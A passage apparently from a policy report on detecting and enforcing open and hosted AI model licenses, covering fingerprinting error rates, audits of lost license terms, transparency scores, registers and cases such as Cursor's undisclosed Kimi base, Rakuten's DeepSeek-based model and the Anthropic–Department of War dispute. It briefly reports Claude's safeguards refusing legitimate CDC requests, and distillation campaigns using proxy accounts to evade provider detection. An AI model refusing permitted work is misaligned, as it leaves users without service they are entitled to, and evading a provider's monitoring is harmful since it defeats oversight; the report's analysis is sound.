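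False alarms matter more than missed cases here. A test with Bruckner's 7.3% error rates would catch about 19 of the 20 users, slightly more than before, but would also flag about 72 innocent companies. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would still catch 18 users and flag only one innocent company. Checking each product against many models increases false alarms. With ten unrelated models and an independent 1% risk for each, an innocent product has almost a 10% chance of matching at least one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for lacking provable control over such errors and proposes a procedure that identifies a set of models with a guaranteed minimum probability of including every true relative.

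### Further proof

A licensor with 28 flagged products could start by testing them again. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 16 real users would remain flagged and almost certainly no innocent companies. But both tests may well wrongly flag a product that resembles the licensor's model for innocent reasons, particularly if both compare answers. The second test should therefore use a different method, or at least new questions and controls from the product's own field.

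Ordinary evidence may identify a hidden model faster than technical tests. A model's name in a product's network traffic, like the identifier found in the traffic of the coding tool Cursor, can be more persuasive than a similarity score. Download records, invoices and former employees may also help. The licensor can also ask the company which model it uses. An innocent company may be willing to answer, and one that merely forgot a notice may add it.

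If the company denies using the model, the best remaining test is for a neutral expert to compare the weights. The comparison could clear or implicate the company without either side seeing the other's weights. But the Llama 4 and older Gemma licenses don't give the licensor a right to audit, so it would need the company's consent or a court order. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the sole basis for enforcement, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool labels even a very strong match only "statistically consistent" with descent.

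### From a match to a breach

Even if the expert confirms that a product runs on the licensor's model, the licensor doesn't know what the company uses the model for, who the users are, how much revenue the product brings in or whether the company has a private license. How much these gaps matter depends on the restriction.

| Restriction | What a match contributes | What the licensor still has to find out |
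|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Most of the case, because anyone can see whether the notice is missing | Whether the duty applies to this company |
| Excluded country or owner | A strong case if the company's location and owners are public | Whether the company got the model in some permitted way |
| Limit on users or revenue | Proof that the company uses the model | Its size, and whether it has a separate agreement |
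| Duty to pass on the license terms | A strong case if the weights are online | Who uploaded them and what terms came with them |
| Prohibited use | Very little | Which task the model performs |
| Ban on training with outputs | Little or nothing | What data the company used for training |

These tests can therefore be most useful for enforcing attribution rules, provided the licensor can show that the duty to attribute applies. They can also help enforce exclusions by country or ownership, since a licensor can often look up where a company is based.

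The tests are least useful for enforcing the restrictions that protect the public. An electric company that breaks Meta's rule against using Llama to manage the grid probably does so on an internal system that outsiders cannot query. Bans on training a new model with a restricted model's outputs are also hard to enforce, because the two models share no weights and similar answers may come from text that both developers found on the web.

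### How far the tests raise the chance of discovery

A detection rate is the chance that a test works when someone runs it. A company's actual risk is that rate multiplied by the chance that the licensor tests the company's product and by the chance that the licensor can then prove its case.

A company might remove the "Built with Llama" notice from its public chatbot. If the licensor tests one such product in five, detects the model in 88% of those tests and proves half of the cases it detects, the chance of discovery is about 9%. In the earlier disclosure model, a 9% chance makes disclosure the better choice if only licensees that come forward can cure a breach, but it is far too low if no licensee can. If the licensor relies on a watermark that detects only 20% of fine-tuned copies, the chance falls to 2%, and hiding is the better choice under either rule.

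A test run from outside has almost no chance of exposing a hidden model in an internal tool, however good the test becomes. A licensor that hosts the model has account records and logs, so it has less need of these tests except to find resellers. The tests should help most with open-weight models in public products, where the licensor previously had almost no evidence.

A researcher, customer or competitor can also test a public product by querying it for a few cents, without the licensor's help, and may have more reason to do so than a licensor that would lose a customer. Bengio and colleagues caution that overly broad tracking of models could turn into surveillance of legitimate research and private use. Testing products that are already public raises less of that concern than requiring every user of a model to keep logs.

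## Audits of public records of model use

Auditors can sometimes identify the model a product uses without testing the product, because many programmers publish their code and the code often names the model it loads. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada used these public records in three large audits and found that developers rarely pass on a model's license terms. But someone who names a model in public code isn't hiding it, so the audits provide much more evidence about lost license information than about concealment.

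### Following licenses from datasets to applications

The team looked at datasets on Hugging Face, the models that developers trained on them, and the applications that load those models. They found the applications by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for each model's full name, such as "microsoft/codebert-base". They then analyzed the Python files to confirm that the code loads the model and doesn't just mention it in a comment. They used a scanning program to identify the licenses in each application's files.

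| Audit | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| License drift (2025) | 362,424 links between a model and an application | The two licenses conflict in 128,568 links (35.5%) |
| Permissive washing (February 2026) | 4,077 models with permissive labels | 132 models (3.2%) include both the license text and a copyright notice |
| License laundering (July 2026) | 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application | In 91,067 chains (39.2%), a source with no clear license leads to a definite label |

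In their license-drift audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected records of about 1.6 million models and traced the 9,112 that had more than 20 "likes". In most of the conflicts they found (84.9%), the model had an AI-specific license that limits how people may use it, and the application had a permissive license. By their count, only 0.4% of the repositories that use models with AI-specific licenses met those licenses' obligations.

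The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how conflicts are defined. Two older sets of rules gave rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues reply that the older rules overlook AI-specific licenses, so they can't detect breaches of them. But their own count may include many applications that breach nothing. They note that AI-specific licenses generally let programmers put their own code under a different license, as long as they include the model's terms. An application that loads a model by name also usually doesn't contain the weights. Anyone who runs it downloads the model from Hugging Face and can read the license there. If the license only imposes duties on people who distribute the model, the programmer may have no duties under it. Leaving out permissively licensed applications of AI-licensed models reduces the conflicts to 19,354, or about 5% of the links.

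Most of the conflicts would also be easy to fix. The team built a tool that suggests compatible licenses, and for 86.4% of the conflicts it found at least one that the application could adopt. In the other cases, the programmers would have to replace the model. A new license on the code would not undo a prohibited use or permit use by a company that the model's license excludes.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (July 2026) traced licenses from datasets to applications. They started with 294,012 chains and removed those with a model that no application loads directly or a license they couldn't classify. Of the remaining 232,270, 62.3% included at least one dataset, model or application with no clear license. In many of these, a definite license appeared further along the chain. For example, the image collection ImageNet-1K declares no license, but a Facebook model trained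 on it carries an Apache 2.0 label. A programmer who sees that label could easily assume the rights to the images are settled.

Of the 87,639 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a recognized license, 37.5% lost at least one kind of license. Applications kept a model's AI-specific license 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 applications that use StarCoder, a model that writes code, and have a known license, 314 had dropped StarCoder's AI-specific license. Someone who builds on one of those applications might never learn that some uses of StarCoder are prohibited.

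That 4.2% is about ten times the 0.4% in the license-drift audit, and differences between the samples may explain the gap. The July audit covers only the 7.1% of models whose developers list their training data on Hugging Face. Many commercial developers keep their data secret, so the audit leaves out their restricted models. Both figures are very low, but neither is a reliable estimate for restricted models as a whole.

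Counting chains also gives popular models a lot of weight. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 listed training datasets, and 1,656 applications use it. It could therefore account for as many as 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The figure of 91,067 also includes sources that Jewitt and colleagues couldn't interpret. They counted the label "other" as no clear license, although a developer may choose it for a model with a clear custom license.

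### Careless omissions and hidden models

The remaining audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why so many license terms disappear. It covered only datasets, models and applications labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. Even these permissive licenses normally require anyone who redistributes a model to include the license text and the copyright notice. The team looked for nearly complete license texts and for notices that name a rights holder.

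Only 3.2% of the models and 2.3% of the datasets had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face, only 7 (1.5%) had both. The team then checked 2,104 links from models with complete documents to applications. The application preserved the model's copyright notice in 121 of them (5.75%).

The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers looked for exact copies of each notice, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and would miss reworded ones. They also searched only files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE or README. In a comparison with full scans of 380 applications, this shortcut missed every license in 15% of them. But these errors are far too small to explain why about 94% of the notices were missing.

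This result is a useful benchmark because a programmer who uses an Apache-licensed model has almost no reason to hide it. If most programmers omit notices even for these models, a missing notice for a restricted model is weak evidence of concealment. The benchmark isn't exact, since the permissive-washing audit looked for copyright notices while the other two audits compared kinds of license.

Ignorance and website design are more likely explanations. Hugging Face asks uploaders to choose a license label for a model's page, while programmers on GitHub usually add a separate license file. Application developers can't copy a license text that the model's developer never supplied. Missing licenses are also common in ordinary software. Earlier research that Jewitt and colleagues cite found no license file in 34% of GitHub repositories, compared with the July audit's finding that 24.9% of chains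 with a licensed model ended at an application with no declared license.

The audits don't measure intent, although the terms "laundering" and "washing" suggest dishonesty. They also don't establish that every lost license is a breach. Whether a dataset's license binds the developer of a model trained on it is an open legal question, which the permissive-washing audit doesn't address.

The audits almost certainly miss concealed use, because their search finds an application only if the programmer wrote the model's name in public code, where the licensor could find it with the same search. None of the three samples includes companies that rename a restricted model and run it on private servers, and most internal tools at hospitals, banks and government agencies are also missing. The samples may also include abandoned experiments that nobody uses, although the permissive-washing audit excluded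 projects without a "star" from another user.

The same records could provide better evidence of intent. GitHub normally keeps a project's earlier versions, so researchers could look for programmers who deleted a model's license but kept using the model. Some deletions would be innocent, but a deletion is at least a deliberate act. The three audits recorded whether terms were present but didn't examine how missing terms had disappeared.

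Searching public code is a very cheap way for a licensor to monitor licensees. In the inspection game, cheaper inspections reduce breaches only among licensees whose breaches the inspections can find. A search of public code would mostly find programmers who forgot the terms or never saw them, and the licensor could often solve the problem with a polite message.

### What developers publish about use and enforcement

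Developers can also publish information about who uses their models. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about each of 13 developers and gave a point for each sufficient disclosure. The average score fell from 58 to about 41.

The two averages are not directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new questions and adapted the other 36 from earlier ones. They made some questions harder. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for vaguely describing what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

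The group of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney, all new to the Index. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The Index team gathered public information on six companies itself, so those companies had less opportunity to earn points by disclosing something new.

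Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in the later one, and Meta lost 29 points.

Five questions were about how much people use a model, what they use it for and where. Companies earned 25% of the available points on these, and none gave detailed figures for the use of its main model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all let people download their main models, earned no points, but Google, which hosts its own, earned none either.

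A developer can score high without knowing where its models are. IBM earned 80% on these questions, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned 100%. Both disclose that they lack information from their customers about how, and how much, those customers use the models. The Index can award a point for such a disclosure if the developer names who holds the information. This sensibly rewards honesty, but the public still doesn't learn how, or how much, the models are used.

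Developers did much better on their use policies, with an average of 69%, mainly because they publish their rules. All 13 earned both points for describing who may use their models and for what. They earned only 19 of the 39 points available for disclosing how they enforce their policies, how often they do so, and whether the policies differ by region. Anthropic earned all three of its points and Meta earned none. Meta publishes a list of forbidden uses but too little about enforcement to earn points on the Index. It may do more than it reports, because a developer that monitors licensees in secret gets the same score as one that doesn't monitor them.

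Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal in 2026, but no 2026 edition of the Index seems to have appeared by early December. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on the 2025 decline.

A more recent review, published by Partnership on AI in April 2026, was somewhat more encouraging. It reported that the leading developers had made significant progress in sharing usage information, but only moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. Nine of the review's 13 developers were also in the Index, according to the list in Smith (2026), *Report on foundation model impacts released*. The two findings are compatible because the review measured improvement over a year, while the Index measured how much a company disclosed. Partnership on AI also found that developers that host their models can study how people use them without compromising privacy,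 as Anthropic has done with a million conversations.

### Better records from licensees

Licensees could provide fuller records. The table compares four ways of getting these records and shows whether, under each, a licensee with an incurable breach would still have reason to leave the model out of them.

| Measure | Who learns what | Who can verify it | Reason to omit an incurable breach |
|---|---|---|---|
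| Component list | Customers learn which models are in a product | Anyone, if the code is public; otherwise someone with access to the supplier's systems | Strong, because a customer may tell the licensor |
| Model card | Anyone who visits a model's page learns where it came from | Anyone who can compare the weights, unless the developer only trained on another model's outputs | Strong, because the licensor can read the card |
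| Confidential report | The licensor or a third party learns of a particular use | The recipient, if it has a right to inspect | Strong with a licensor, weaker with a third party that keeps names secret |
| Public register | Everyone learns which organization uses which model, and for what | Regulators, customers and people who can test the product | Very strong, because everyone can read the entry |

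A component list, or bill of materials, is a machine-readable file that names the parts of a software product. Two widely used standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe AI models, their datasets and the connections between them. Jewitt and colleagues point out that nothing fills in these lists automatically. A company therefore has to find out which models it uses before it can list them.

A tool that did this work would help companies that don't know whether they are in breach. In the earlier example, a company that thought it had a one-in-five chance of being in breach would gain from checking only if it cost less than 0.04, even with a right to cure. An automatic list could bring that cost close to zero.

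It would do less to change the mind of a company that already knows about its breach, which can leave the model off the list or name a different one. But a customer who relied on a false list might sue, a risk the company wouldn't face if it stayed silent. If this adds 5 to the company's loss when someone discovers the breach, a licensee with no right to cure in the earlier disclosure model would hide the breach up to a discovery chance of 56%, instead of 79%. That is a real improvement, but 56% is still far above the chance of discovery that most licensees probably face.

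Suppliers also have honest reasons to keep the list of models they use private. A competitor could learn from it how they built their product, and an attacker could look for weaknesses in the listed models. Suppliers can show the list only to customers who promise to keep it confidential, but then researchers can't see it.

### Better model cards

A model card is the page where a developer describes a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card and 425 stated a license, but only 106 included a use policy. Alibaba has a use policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it on their cards. Licensees are unlikely to follow or pass on rules they have never seen, so licensors could help by putting their terms on the card.

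The paper proposes a standard card that would also disclose a model's "heritage", including the models it was built from and any that generated its training data. DeepSeek already discloses part of this for its distilled models, which are subject to both the MIT license and the terms of the models it built them from. With that information, a company can check the original model's license before it downloads a model derived from it.

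Anyone can compare weights to check which model a published fine-tuned model was built from, but this doesn't work for a separate model trained on another model's outputs in breach of its license. The developer of such a model might have to scrap it if the licensor found out, so the developer has good reason to leave the source off the model card and little risk of being contradicted. An honest developer may also object to a detailed card, because its mix of training data could be its main advantage over competitors.

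Even a perfect card describes only where a model came from. It doesn't reveal that a hospital later put the model to use.

### Confidential reports

A licensee might be more willing to report its use of a model if the report were confidential. If the report goes to the licensor, confidentiality protects the licensee's reputation and trade secrets but not its license. In the disclosure model, a licensee that reports without a right to cure still takes a loss of 10. Confidentiality wouldn't make much difference unless the licensee also had a right to cure, or at least a firm promise of leniency.

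An independent body could collect reports from licensees, publish totals for each model and industry, and promise never to give names to licensors. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a name leaks and the licensee then loses 12. Its expected loss from reporting would be 0.6, far less than 10. The licensee still gains nothing by reporting, so it would need a reward or a legal duty to report. A duty could work with an expected penalty of just over 0.6 for not reporting, which a regulator could achieve much more easily than a penalty large enough to make the licensee give up its model.

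This arrangement requires everyone to accept that some breaches will continue. Licensors would reasonably object to a body that knows who is breaking their terms and won't tell them. Secrecy would be hard to defend if a report described a dangerous use, so the body would probably need an exception for serious harm. Licensees with the most dangerous breaches would then have a reason to stay away. A court might also order the body to hand over names. If licensees thought that likely, the 5% in the example would be much too low.

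The body would also have to check what licensees report, because otherwise the public would have little reason to trust the totals it publishes. It could inspect a sample of licensees, comparing weights and reading usage logs under a duty of confidentiality. To protect privacy, it should read logs only where a simpler check isn't enough.

### Public registers

A public register would come closest to showing which models are in use where. It could list each organization, the model and version it uses, and the purpose. The Index already includes questions about a small part of this, such as each developer's five largest business users and five largest government contracts. Those questions are among seven about a model's products, users and benefits, on which developers earned only 29% of the points, and Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI earned none.

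A register could mislead readers who assumed it was complete. Suppose 1,000 organizations use restricted models, 900 with permission and 100 in incurable breach. If 80% of the permitted users register but only 5% of the others do, the register will have 725 entries, 5 of them breaches. Someone who studied it would estimate a breach rate of 0.7%, when the true rate is 10%. More registrations from permitted users would make the register look more complete and lower this estimate further.

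Registration also has drawbacks for organizations that have done nothing wrong. A bank might not want criminals to know which model screens its transactions, and a small company could reveal its plans by registering a product before launch. Individuals who run a model at home have a strong claim to privacy, and their use has little effect on anyone else. A register limited to consequential uses by organizations, such as decisions about patients or welfare benefits, would avoid many of these problems. It could list each model's name and general purpose publicly while reserving technical details for a regulator.

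Putting the duty on the organization that uses a product, instead of the company that supplied it, may also help. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool usually has no breach of its own to hide, and it can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't name the model. The supplier can still lie, but the customer may ask for proof, and a public entry gives competitors and former employees a specific claim to contradict.

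## Reported cases of undisclosed or disputed model use

Public records mostly identify people who weren't hiding their model use. Reported cases come closer to hidden use, because in each one someone either identified a model that a company hadn't named or accused a customer of getting around a restriction. These cases also show that companies may stay silent for reasons unrelated to losing a license.

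### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes an AI tool for programmers, launched a coding model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found this out within hours by sending Cursor's network traffic through a program that displays each request. The model's identifier contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views.

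Cursor admitted the same day that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it was a mistake not to name the base model from the start. Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on March 20. Moonshot added that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership."

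Cursor failed to disclose the model, but it may not have breached the license. Kimi K2.5 has an MIT license with an added attribution rule, much like Kimi K3's. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue must display the model's name, even if they use a model derived from it. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user quoted this rule and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it.

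Cursor probably exceeded the revenue threshold of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. VentureBeat reports that the company was valued at $29.3 billion, so its revenue would have been below the threshold only if investors had valued it at more than 122 times its annual revenue.

It is harder to tell whether the clause applied to Cursor. Cursor got the model through Fireworks AI, and a private agreement could have waived the notice, as the later Kimi K3 license does for certified partners. In its statement, Moonshot AI confirmed that Cursor had permission to use the model but didn't mention attribution, and having permission doesn't rule out breaking a condition attached to it. VentureBeat suggests only that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at first.

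There is also little evidence that Cursor actively concealed its use of Kimi. Fynn noticed that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception and that Composer 2 didn't, and Cursor quickly blocked it again. But companies also block interception for ordinary security reasons, and a company determined to hide Kimi would probably have removed the name from the identifier.

Cursor has since been more open, though by then it had little to gain from silence. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the next version, Composer 2.5, as based on Kimi K2.5, and reports that Cursor published its training method for Composer 2 in a paper. On its website, Fireworks AI also names Kimi as the base of Composer 2.

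### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

In the same week, the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 with a similar gap in its description. In its launch announcement, Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and said it had developed the model as part of a project promoted by the economy ministry. On the model card, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community," but as of July 2026 it still hadn't named a base model there.

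According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, developers opened the configuration file of Rakuten's model within a day and found the label "deepseek_v3", which refers to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The number and size of the layers also matched. Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion parameters, the same as DeepSeek V3.

This is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, because a configuration file describes a model's design, and another company could copy the design and train its own weights. Since Rakuten published the weights, researchers could settle the question by comparing them with DeepSeek's. KOCPC goes too far when it calls the model a repackaged DeepSeek V3, because the file doesn't show how much training Rakuten added.

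KOCPC also reports that Rakuten deleted DeepSeek's MIT license and added a NOTICE file, which projects under the Apache 2.0 license usually use to credit other people's work. Rakuten may have left out DeepSeek's license notice and then corrected the omission, but a single secondhand account isn't enough to establish either.

Rakuten's duties would also depend on which version of DeepSeek V3 it used. The original December 2024 version came with use restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that DeepSeek replaced its own license with the MIT license for the March 2025 update. The two versions have the same design, so the configuration file can't distinguish them. If Rakuten started from the later version, it could fix a missing notice by adding a text file. If it started from the original, it may also have had to pass on DeepSeek's restrictions,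 which it couldn't easily impose on people who had already downloaded the model under Apache 2.0.

### Why a company might omit a name

If Cursor was required to name Kimi, it could have done so with one line of text. The same is true of Rakuten if it used the later version of DeepSeek V3. Fear of losing a license therefore doesn't explain their silence well.

VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may have had two other motives. Investors valued the company as an AI research lab, and a launch that credited another lab's model might have weakened that image. Moonshot AI is also Chinese, and some businesses and government agencies care about where their software comes from. These are the outlet's inferences, and neither Cursor executive gave such a reason.

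Rakuten had a similar interest in its image, since it was presenting a national achievement in a government-backed project. But both base models were Chinese, so the two cases don't show whether the companies specifically wanted to hide a Chinese model or would have been just as quiet about an American one. Launches built on American models would be a useful comparison, but VentureBeat argues that there were few, because Western developers offered hardly any open models strong enough for a product like Cursor's.

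DW reported in July 2026 that President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models. The threat came too late to explain Cursor's decision in March, but it gives other American companies a reason to keep quiet about using them.

The companies may also have been careless, or may have thought of the models as their own. In the audits of public code, developers dropped about 94% of copyright notices even when they had no reason to hide anything. Cursor's staff could have seen Kimi as just one ingredient, given Robinson's figure of three-quarters for Cursor's own training. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for a launch announcement, which a company usually writes more carefully than a license file.

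This kind of motive changes the disclosure model considerably. Suppose a company loses 4 in prestige and customers when its base model is named, whoever names it, and spends another 1 to cure the breach. Disclosure then brings a total loss of 5. If only licensees that come forward can cure a breach, hiding the model is the better choice as long as the chance of discovery is below 28%, compared with 4% before. If the licensor is also forgiving after discovery, that threshold rises to 90%. Moonshot AI's public response to Cursor was very forgiving.

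A licensor can't solve this with a right to cure, because the company would have to cure a missing attribution by publishing the name it wanted to leave out. The licensor could offer to keep the matter confidential, but then it would give up the attribution.

### What the host of a model can see

No one has shown that either Cursor or Rakuten committed an incurable breach. Breaches involving excluded owners or forbidden training on outputs are much harder to cure. Disputes about them mostly involve hosted models, where the developer has the most opportunity to monitor use.

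Besides keeping account records and logs, a host can screen requests automatically. Safeguards in the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude model can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such safeguards also block some legitimate requests. In 2025, the commercial model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its technology partners to fix this.

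The developer sees less when someone else stands between it and the user:

| How the customer reaches the model | What the developer can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Account details, requests and volume | Who ultimately owns the customer, and what it does with the answers |
| A cloud partner | Whatever the partner agrees to share | Other account details and requests |
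| A reseller | The reseller's account and its combined traffic | Which of the reseller's customers sent a request |
| Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies | Feedback and requests for help from the agency | The agency's prompts and how it uses the model |

If a host deletes its logs of requests after 30 days and receives a tip about a prohibited use three months after it happened, the relevant logs will be gone. The host may still have billing records, which show how much the customer used the model but not for what. It could keep requests for longer, but it would then be storing more medical records and trade secrets that could leak.

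Even complete logs can't prove some breaches. A customer that sends a million difficult questions may be collecting answers to train a rival model, or it may be testing its own product. Any training would happen later on other computers, so the logs wouldn't record it.

### Excluded owners

Anthropic's ban on businesses with majority owners in unsupported regions, such as China, is especially hard to monitor.

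If a new funding round raised a Chinese investor's stake in a Singapore startup from 45% to 55%, the startup would lose its right to use Claude that day, although its staff, address and requests would be the same. Anthropic would have to ask the startup about the change or find it in company records, which may list only another holding company.

A startup that answers honestly loses access unless the investor sells. If it has no practical way to keep access, it would do better to lie unless the chance of discovery was above 79%, the threshold in the disclosure model. Anthropic could lower that threshold a little by giving customers a few months to replace the AI model after an ownership change. This would be reasonable for a startup that had bought access legitimately, but less so for a subsidiary whose owner had set it up to avoid the rule.

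### The dispute over distillation

The most serious accusations of hidden use concern distillation. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of extracting the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. ASIS International quotes the memo as describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" that helped the campaigns evade detection. Account checks work poorly against such campaigns because each account can look like a separate, ordinary customer.

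American authorities repeated the accusation publicly in September. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story from November, gives some of the replies. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The official also said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one of several factors, including better engineering and data.

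Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict its use for competing models, though OpenAI allows some exceptions. An accusation of breach therefore depends on who collected the model's answers, under what terms and for what kind of model.

Outsiders have little evidence to check the claims about proxy accounts. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) observed that the April allegation appeared to rest on American AI companies' suspicions. These companies hold the logs and know more than anyone else, but they also compete with the companies they suspect. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. That may be true of the politics, but it doesn't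 show that the accounts don't exist.

The Fudan article also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate against unauthorized distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Sharing information should reduce free riding among licensors.

Other uses of American models were never secret. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for its November story. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers explained in 2025 how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

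Researchers with military ties have published similar work. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that these researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defense systems.

If any of this work broke the providers' terms, the breach would be hard to cure, because the researchers would have to discard the models they had trained. Yet they named the American models in print. The disclosure model can explain this openness, although it seems to contradict the prediction that licensees hide incurable breaches. A team that has finished collecting answers loses almost nothing if the provider closes its account, and a lawsuit against a Chinese university or military institute is unlikely. Some researchers may also have believed that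 their work didn't compete with OpenAI's products, or may never have read the terms.

A company that needs new answers from the model every week has much more to lose, and is the kind of user that would pay for a network of proxy accounts. The licensee's continued need for the licensor may therefore matter more than whether a breach can be cured.

### When a customer sees the licensor as the risk

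Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, shows how much a licensor can lose by trying to limit how an important customer uses its model, and perhaps by asking about that use. Nobody has accused the department of hiding a breach.

The Defense Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for surveillance with AI. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.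 Days later, the department formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the department kept to the terms, and in practice it knew about as little as the developer of an open-weight model does. According to the district court's order, Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. It also couldn't see the prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department was using it.

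A question about actual use played a part in the designation. Under Secretary Emil Michael ended his four-page memo on the department's reasons by complaining that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, even though, he said, the contract clearly permitted that use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

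Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence in the record of whether the executive's question was about Claude's reliability, the law or morality. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company didn't object to the use. The question also wasn't the main cause of the designation. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's insistence on its restrictions first, and a federal appeals court later concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing the "all lawful uses" term.

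The department has a serious argument that a military that depends on a model needs to know its supplier won't interfere during an operation. Anthropic replied that it has no back door or remote switch, and the department has since backed away from claiming that it does. But the appeals court pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training, and that the department will need new versions because it can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber." Michael also said that Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to request exceptions to its restrictions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

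Anthropic says it stated its restrictions openly in a contract and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department and outside cloud companies test each new version of Claude before deployment, and the record contains no explanation of why those tests wouldn't reveal a change in its behavior. Judge Lin also found the department's conduct hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The department had threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and on March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

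The courts have reached different results because the department used two laws. On August 27, Judge Lin set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the other, which the department had made under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. The majority held that the definition doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had not meant to punish a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

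On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The second designation stands until the court agrees to rehear the case.

Other licensors may decide it is safer not to ask. In the inspection game, raising the goodwill lost by inspecting a compliant licensee from 0.5 to 10 raises the breach rate from 33% to 84%. Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. It also presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

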